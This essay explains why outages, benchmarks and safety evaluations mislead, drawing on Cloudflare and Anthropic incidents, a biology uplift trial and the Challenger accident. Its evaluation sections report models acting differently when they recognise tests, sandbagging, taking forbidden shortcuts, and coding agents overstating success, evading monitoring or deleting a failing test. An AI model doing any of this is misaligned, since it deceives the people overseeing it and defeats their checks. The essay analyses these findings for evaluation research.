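Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies' sites, had two such outages within three weeks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the first to a change in database permissions that engineers were applying gradually. Every five minutes, a program used that database to make a new file for Cloudflare's bot detector. The file normally listed about 60 features, the characteristics the detector uses to tell bots from people. After the change, the database returned duplicate entries, and the list grew to more than 200. The software that read the file had reserved memory for only 200 features, so it stopped with an error.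 Cloudflare sent each new file to its whole network right away because operators of malicious bots change their tactics quickly.

Rolling the change out gradually made the problem harder to diagnose. The program made a bad file when it queried a part of the database that already had the new permissions, and a good file otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which looked to the engineers like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, hosted on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened that suspicion. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic was not flowing normally until 14:30.

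Cloudflare (2025) reports that on December 5 its engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. Nobody had ever used the tool's off switch on that type of firewall rule, and doing so triggered a bug that had been in the code for many years. Websites that accounted for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors for about 25 minutes.

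| Outage | Released gradually | Sent everywhere at once | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The sensor program | A description of an attack technique | A specific pattern in the 21st field |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New quota-checking code | A quota policy | Blank fields |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions | The bot detector's list of features | More than 200 entries |
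| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A larger inspection limit | A setting that turned off a test tool | An off switch used on a new type of rule |

All three companies applied staged rollouts to programs but allowed some data or settings to skip them. Data determines which parts of a program run, so a harmless-looking file can make millions of computers run an instruction for the first time. CrowdStrike stressed in both of its reports that the July file was configuration data and not code, but that distinction matters less than it seems to.

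### What Cloudflare changed

After the November outage, Cloudflare told hundreds of customers that it would stop single updates from spreading so widely. It had not finished this work by the December 5 outage, although the system that spread the second fault was already under review. The company believes this work would have helped contain the December outage. It temporarily locked down all changes to its network.

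By May 2026, Cloudflare had announced that its "Code Orange: Fail Small" programme was complete. Teams whose products handle customer traffic now release settings in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback, as they already did with programs. Cloudflare built a shared tool, Snapstone, because this had previously taken each team a lot of work. According to the announcement, "in most cases" internal settings no longer reach the network instantly.

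Cloudflare also changed how its software handles bad input. If the bot detector receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the previous one, or lets traffic through without a bot score if there is no previous file. For each important product, engineers decided whether a failed check should let traffic through or stop it. The choice depends on the product, because approving every request for an hour is safe when a quota check breaks but not when a login check does.

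The company has started dividing its services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, has a copy that handles only free customers and gets each update first. Engineers updated Workers more than 50 times in one week of April, so a company can limit the spread of changes and still release them often.

These measures fit the two outages well because both triggers caused errors as soon as they reached a server, so a small first stage would have shown the errors within minutes. Such a stage would not expose a problem with a setting that has no effect until a later event, just as the gradual release of Google's code in May did not reveal the fault that blank fields triggered in June.

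### Mistakes in error handling

Cloudflare attributes both of its outages to code that assumed its input would always be valid. Research on other systems suggests that this is a common cause of very large failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used programs for storing and processing data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It classed 48 of them as catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost service or data.

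In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software had detected an earlier, smaller error, but the code for handling it was wrong. Some of the mistakes were trivial, such as error-handling code that was empty or contained only a note to write it later. The team estimated that simple tests of error-handling code would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Developers tend not to test this code because it runs only after something else has gone wrong, and a rollout under normal conditions doesn't run it either.

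The November outage at Cloudflare fits this pattern because a function reported that the list was too long, and the code that called it shut the program down instead of falling back on the old list. The Google and CrowdStrike faults are slightly different, because their programs crashed without detecting the blank field or the missing value. The 92% figure comes from only 48 failures in five similar programs, so it may not hold for other software.

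Yuan and colleagues found that almost all of the 198 failures could be reproduced on three machines or fewer, despite the size of the systems. Most required more than one event, often in a particular order, but 90% required no more than three events. A small test setup can therefore reproduce many faults that a worldwide rollout misses, if testers supply the right events.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

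An outage can continue after engineers remove its trigger. In us-central1, Google had turned off the faulty code within 40 minutes, but so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. Google had to slow down the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. It had not programmed the copies to wait for random, increasing intervals before trying again, a standard precaution that spreads out the load.

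*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a class of outages in which a temporary problem pushes a system into a bad state and the system's reactions keep it there. Retries are a common cause.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Customers' programs retry up to twice if they get no answer in time. A brief fault stops all answers, so each request becomes three and the load rises to 2,100 a second. When engineers fix the fault, the service is still receiving more than twice what it can handle. Requests wait so long in the queue that the programs give up and retry before the answers arrive, so the load stays at 2,100.

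Engineers can break the cycle by cutting new requests to below 333 a second, since even with two retries each, the total would be less than 1,000. Once the queue clears, they can let traffic return to 700. The service is healthy at 700 requests a second until something disturbs it, so monitoring in normal conditions does not reveal the danger. A company could avoid the danger by always staying below 333, but it would need more than twice as many servers.

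*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from public incident reports. It attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this mechanism. Companies choose which incidents to describe publicly and in how much detail, so these counts show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

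The events in us-central1 look like a metastable failure, though Google doesn't use the term. Cloudflare had a milder version on November 18. After engineers restored the bot detector, a backlog of login attempts and retries overwhelmed the dashboard customers use to manage their sites, and it worked poorly for most of another hour. A team that practises only removing faulty code will not be ready for this stage of an outage.

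### Hidden faults at an AI laboratory

AI laboratories run the same kinds of infrastructure, but their faults often produce no error message. Anthropic had three such faults in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem.

One fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. According to the postmortem, it began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while most noticed nothing.

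A second fault, in the settings of some servers, occasionally corrupted the model's choice of words. The third was a latent bug in a compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's AI chips. The bug sometimes dropped the most likely next token from the model's options, and it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic had installed a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and this workaround happened to hide the compiler bug. In August 2025, engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause, and the removal triggered the bug.

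Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. Willison's *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If a model makes an error early in a task and corrects it later, an evaluation that scores only the final result counts the task as a success. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), declared the incident over on September 17, six weeks after the first fault appeared.

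Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began running them in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company seemed to lack unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. The objection has some force for the compiler bug, because a unit test can check directly whether the software keeps the most likely token, while an occasional lost token may be hard to detect in the score for a long task. But the bug appeared and disappeared depending on apparently unrelated conditions, so even a direct test could have missed it.

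Seven months later Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its programming assistant. One problem was that Anthropic had lowered the default level of reasoning to make answers faster, a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. Another was a hidden fault in a change shipped on March 26, 2026. The change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software kept deleting it at every later step. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it no longer had a record of why it had made earlier decisions.

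The change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that runs without an hour's break cannot trigger the fault. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to reproduce, one of them a display change that hid the symptoms in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on April 10. Claude Opus 4.7 later found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code and its full context to review, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

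The third problem was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on April 16 after weeks of internal testing. When a broader set of evaluations was run later, performance fell by 3% on one of them. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57% of tasks passed takes about 4,200 tasks per version, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests, or fewer if engineers compare the two versions task by task.

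Users again supplied much of the evidence. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had begun to edit code straight away more often, instead of studying it first. Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but it describes similar symptoms. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the public version, that it will test every change to the assistant's standing instructions more broadly, and that it will add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. A waiting period gives users time to leave sessions idle and return to them, but it will help only if a metric or complaint then reveals the damage.

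### Causing failures on purpose

Engineers can supply a fault's trigger themselves, which is called fault injection. A developer might make a database return an error during a test, or use fuzzing, in which a program generates many random or malformed inputs. Netflix's Chaos Monkey goes further by shutting down servers at random while they are serving customers, so that engineers have to build services that can lose a server without failing.

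Disaster exercises test people and procedures as well as software. On April 7, 2026, more than 200 Cloudflare employees practised using emergency routes into the company's systems. Such an exercise can reveal that an engineer lacks a password or that a repair tool depends on the service it is meant to repair.

Fault injection works best when the trigger is simple and engineers can recognise the failure. All the triggers in the table are simple, and the failures they cause are recognisable. A test with blank fields, a specific pattern in every field, a list of 201 features, or the off switch applied to each type of rule would have caused an immediate error on a single machine. CrowdStrike now tests every field with something other than a wildcard.

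But the method finds faults only where engineers apply it. CrowdStrike used fuzzing and fault injection on new versions of its sensor before July 2024. Those tests used the description files that existed at the time, none of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. After the outage, the company fuzz-tested that type of description and began extending the method to others.

Testing combinations of conditions is also difficult. If a system has 30 conditions that can each be present or absent, an automated test can work through the 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, but there are more than a billion combinations in all. The finding that 90% of failures needed no more than three events is encouraging, but an engineer still has to think of the right conditions to include, even ones that are easy to test, such as an hour of inactivity.

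To reproduce a metastable failure, a test needs realistic load as well as a fault. Shutting down one server in a quiet test system will not show what happens when thousands of customers' programs retry at once. Engineers can repeat the experiment on the live service, but that might cause the outage they are testing for, so they need to limit the experiment to a small part of the traffic and be able to stop it quickly.

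Since nobody will find every fault in advance, companies also limit how far one change can spread. Gradual copying of data, separate groups of servers and a fallback to the last good version can reduce the damage from an unforeseen fault. Their main drawback is delay. If a security company waits an hour between stages, most of its customers are unprotected against a new attack for that hour. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had fast channels to avoid this delay.

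### Getting the service back

The companies could learn from these outages because they were able to restore their services. Google turned off the new quota checks, Cloudflare put back an old file and later reversed a setting, and Anthropic returned to earlier code. Each then had a working system, a record of what had happened and time to make changes. Cloudflare had a second outage before it finished its repairs, which affected its customers again, but it recovered and could continue the work.

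Recovery was slower at CrowdStrike. The company withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days later.

An outage can also disable the tools people need to respond to it. Google took about an hour to post its first public report on June 12 because the outage had disabled its status page, and some customers lost the monitoring systems they would have used to find out what was wrong. Cloudflare uses its own products to control access to its infrastructure, so a network failure can lock out the engineers who need to fix it. Before 2026, only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. The company has since built backup access to 18 key services.

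## What benchmarks and safety evaluations say about later behaviour

Before a release, an AI laboratory has no outside users to report faults, so it has to predict a model's behaviour from test scores. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, and its developer concludes that users will see it refuse about 99% of such requests. This conclusion assumes that the test measures the property the developer cares about, that the model shows its full ability and usual behaviour during the test, and that use after release resembles the test.

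Any of these can be false while the score stays at 99%. The requests may be so crude that the model is only reacting to a few alarming words. The model may refuse because it recognises a test. After release, people may split a dangerous request into several innocent-looking questions. Testing another 10,000 requests of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not fix any of these problems.

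### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe properties such as personality directly. Researchers who test language models cannot observe reasoning or safety directly either.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 down to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts examined how each benchmark's subject was defined, its tasks chosen and its answers scored.

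About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because people disagree about what terms such as "harmlessness" mean. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their questions entirely from easily available datasets, and another 27% did so in part. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

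Convenient questions can hide gaps in what a benchmark tests. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score therefore does not show that a model can handle large numbers, and repeating the test would not reveal the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it should cover.

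Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If one model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and another answers 82%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce the two-point lead.

The review covers academic benchmarks, and laboratories' private safety tests may be better or worse. Two reviewers examining the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

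A single model can score very differently on different tasks. In results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many academic disciplines. It scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional.

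The two scores use different scales, so the 33-point gap does not measure how much worse the model is at freelance work. One bad part can spoil a whole project, whereas an exam question has only one answer to get right. If every project had three independent parts and the model got each part right 74.2% of the time, it would complete 0.742³, or 41%, of the projects. Real projects do not divide so neatly, but the example shows that a model can do well on short questions and still fail at most longer jobs. The freelance score is therefore more relevant to a company that wants to give the model freelance work.

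### What a failed attempt proves

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, and its score is a lower bound on that ability. If the model succeeds without cheating or having seen the answer before, it can do the task at least some of the time. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts.

Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 5% of attempts. It will probably fail a test that allows one attempt. But someone who can try 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

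Refusals also lower scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the prompts it refused, but significantly lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. Customers may reasonably care about refusals, but an evaluator who counts them as failures does not learn what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

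A lower bound on a model's capabilities is enough for most product decisions, because the company wants to know what the model can do, but safety decisions often depend on what it cannot do, such as helping a beginner make a weapon. Evaluators can raise the lower bound by turning off refusals, adding tools and allowing more attempts. Somebody may still find a better technique after release, so evaluators need to leave a margin for it.

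### Models that recognise tests

Other tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it cheats when it has the chance. Their results can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell evaluations from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The highest scores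 were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 new transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The wording of the questions also mattered, and questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another. Using one fixed set for all models lowered some scores by up to 0.08. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were poorly worded for that model.

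A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted. Researchers measure how often models do so unprompted by looking for mentions of testing in their written reasoning. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compares early and late versions of a model from a single training run. The share of cases in which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This method misses any recognition that the model does not write down.

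Anthropic now also examines its models' internal activity. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a published report on the model's tests, describes an investigator that uses interpretability tools to review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge model then scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice it makes. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to results quoted by cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

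These figures measure how often awareness affected a choice, but not whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's other results.

One way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the model was told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

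The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it suggests that Fable 5.2 may have become better at recognising traps without becoming much more honest, which would explain some of its good results. On a larger set of such traps, the model cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as the next-best model, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

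Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models they tested did worse in these evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a false purpose had a substantial effect in the opposite direction. The gaps between evaluation and real use were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

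This may also help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line identified the test as a benchmark and also described what it measured. Evaluators cannot assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look better.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result can be almost worthless as evidence of how it will behave in real use. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 99.9% of test prompts, it will fail to recognise only about 10 in a test of 10,000, and will have a 90% chance of passing without a single failure. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 0.03%, although the rate in real use could be close to 1%. If an evaluator initially put the probability that the model was of this kind at 10%, and was sure that a well-behaved model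 would pass, the probability after the clean test should still be about 9%.

A developer with access to a model's internals can suppress the signals linked to recognising a test and run the test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such interventions changed safety-relevant behaviour. Outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. In AISI's experiments, Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was targeting were simulated. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models' good behaviour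 came from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Tests built from real use

If models recognise artificial tests, developers can build tests from real use instead. OpenAI does this for chat with simulated deployments, which replay past ChatGPT conversations with answers from a new model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

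The simulations also helped OpenAI predict which problems would become more or less common. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations that had caused trouble before, did so in only 7.

But Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a much simpler method, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Overall, the simulation was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Unlike the simpler method, the simulation can warn a company that a new model will be worse, and it did fairly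 well at this.

Simulating agents is harder, because they edit files, run programs and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used Codex, its coding agent. The imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the imitator had these resources, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Without them, the rate was 11.6%.

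Researchers can also measure misbehaviour directly in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert. Such a study avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it can measure a model only after people have begun to use that model.

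### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some safety questions concern what people can do with a model's help, such as whether a chatbot would help a beginner do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 people had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety classifiers were off.

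Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They each attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for nearly 23,000 hours in total.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the central sequence of three tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that this is only weak evidence against an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group would succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about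 320 people per group.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI raised the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team ran this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished the main sequence.

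Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but AI could plausibly help less in a laboratory than on a computer-based test. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models also frequently suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a novice may not notice such mistakes.

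The null result applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, when newer models were already available. A larger trial would also have tested only the models available while it ran.

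### When a test should trigger stronger safeguards

Developers cannot wait for a trial like this before every release, so they use quicker evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the public version, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

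The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how hard it would be to confirm the judgement on CB-1 by experiment. It does not contradict that judgement, because it tested models that were more than a year older.

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes an account of an exercise in which teams worked on scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

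Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2 and thinks that its decisions of this kind are mostly good. But Mowshowitz thinks the company collects a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", without making clear what result would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, and cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that such research inside the company is moving about 1.9 times as fast.

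There is good reason to expect jumps, because steady progress on individual steps can produce a sharp rise in finished projects. If a project succeeds only when a model gets ten independent steps right, a model that is 70% reliable on each step completes about 3% of projects. At 80% it completes 11%, and at 90% it completes 35%. An evaluator can anticipate this rise by scoring each step separately, as Hong and colleagues did with their participants.

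A jump in feasibility is harder to foresee if one weakness holds back most projects. If the model's poor judgement about which ideas matter keeps the feasibility scores low, someone might work around it by pairing the model with a specialist or organising several copies differently. Many projects could then become feasible at once, perhaps months after release and without any change to the model. The earlier scores would have been correct lower bounds, but they would not have shown how close the model was to the threshold.

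The best defence of threshold tests is that developers can act early. If a company adds safeguards while the margin is still wide, and tests each new model before the margin runs out, it does not need to predict exactly when a model will become dangerous. This works as long as the improvement between two tests, including gains from techniques that users discover, is smaller than the margin. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that the modest improvement in Mythos 5.2 used up the margin. But outsiders cannot check how much margin is left unless Anthropic states in advance which results would lead it to strengthen the safeguards.

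## How organisations respond to near misses and early warnings

A company that states in advance which results will count as a warning is also less likely to dismiss those results later. When nothing bad follows a warning, people tend to conclude that it was unimportant and worry less about the next one. CrowdStrike, for example, was confident in its July 2024 file partly because earlier files had caused no trouble.

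A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses should be a good source of information about rare failures, because they are more common than accidents and do little harm. Sandman writes in *Warning, or False Alarm* that safety professionals assume a fairly constant ratio of accidents to near misses, so they expect more accidents when near misses increase. Most other people find near misses reassuring.

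One event can support both reactions, as in the case of a hypothetical machine that overheats in 1% of runs if its design is sound and 20% if its design is bad. Under either design, one overheating in ten causes an explosion. An engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the design is bad, which puts the risk of an explosion on the next run at 0.29%. Then the machine overheats but happens to cool down without exploding. Because overheating is 20 times as likely with a bad design, the engineer should now put the chance of a bad design at 69% and the risk on the next run at 1.4%, almost five times the earlier figure. A manager who records only that the run ended without an explosion will slightly lower the chance of a bad design, from 10% to 9.8%.

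The manager's reaction would make more sense after many near misses, because a single one is strong evidence that a hazard exists but very weak evidence that the remaining protection works. If the machine overheated 100 times without exploding, the rule of three would put the share of overheatings that cause explosions below about 3%, so the assumed one in ten would look too high.

### Damaged seals before the Challenger accident

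The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have formed a seal. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints. The original design did not allow for any damage. When damage appeared, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied it, calculated that the joint could survive much worse, and classed it as an acceptable risk. Similar damage on later flights then fell within the range they had already accepted. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and widened the range. Vaughan calls this the normalisation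 of deviance. People repeatedly see something that departs from the design, nothing terrible follows, and they come to treat it as normal. In 1985 NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for each flight that followed.

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, on which a lot of gas had leaked past the seals. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill the crew. He later testified that the engineers, who normally had to prove that a launch was safe, had to prove that night that it was unsafe.

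The engineers and managers who debated whether to launch Challenger in cold weather had better evidence than they realised. They looked mainly at flights with damaged seals, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without seal damage. Seals had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include the four coldest would be only about 1 in 300.

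The commission blamed a flawed decision process, in which senior NASA managers never heard about the engineers' objections. Vaughan argues that those involved mostly followed the rules. The signals were mixed, because some flights came back undamaged, and people got used to them as they recurred. Information also got lost between departments and levels of management, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. If Vaughan is right, an organisation cannot prevent this kind of accident just by hiring honest managers and enforcing its procedures.

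### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100, while managers' estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote in an appendix to the commission's report that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

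The 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster were too few to show whether managers were right to put the risk below 1 in 100. If the chance of disaster on each flight had been 1 in 100, there would still have been a 79% chance of 24 successes in a row, so that record was only slightly more likely if the managers were right.

Feynman also objected to NASA's claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three, which NASA based on one having eroded only a third of the way through. Engineers use the term for a structure that can carry three times its expected load without any damage. The O-rings were not meant to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something had gone wrong that nobody fully understood.

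The shuttle flew 135 missions before its retirement in 2011, and NASA lost two of them, or about 1 in 68. Two accidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the 95% range, about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, includes the engineers' figure and is far from the managers'.

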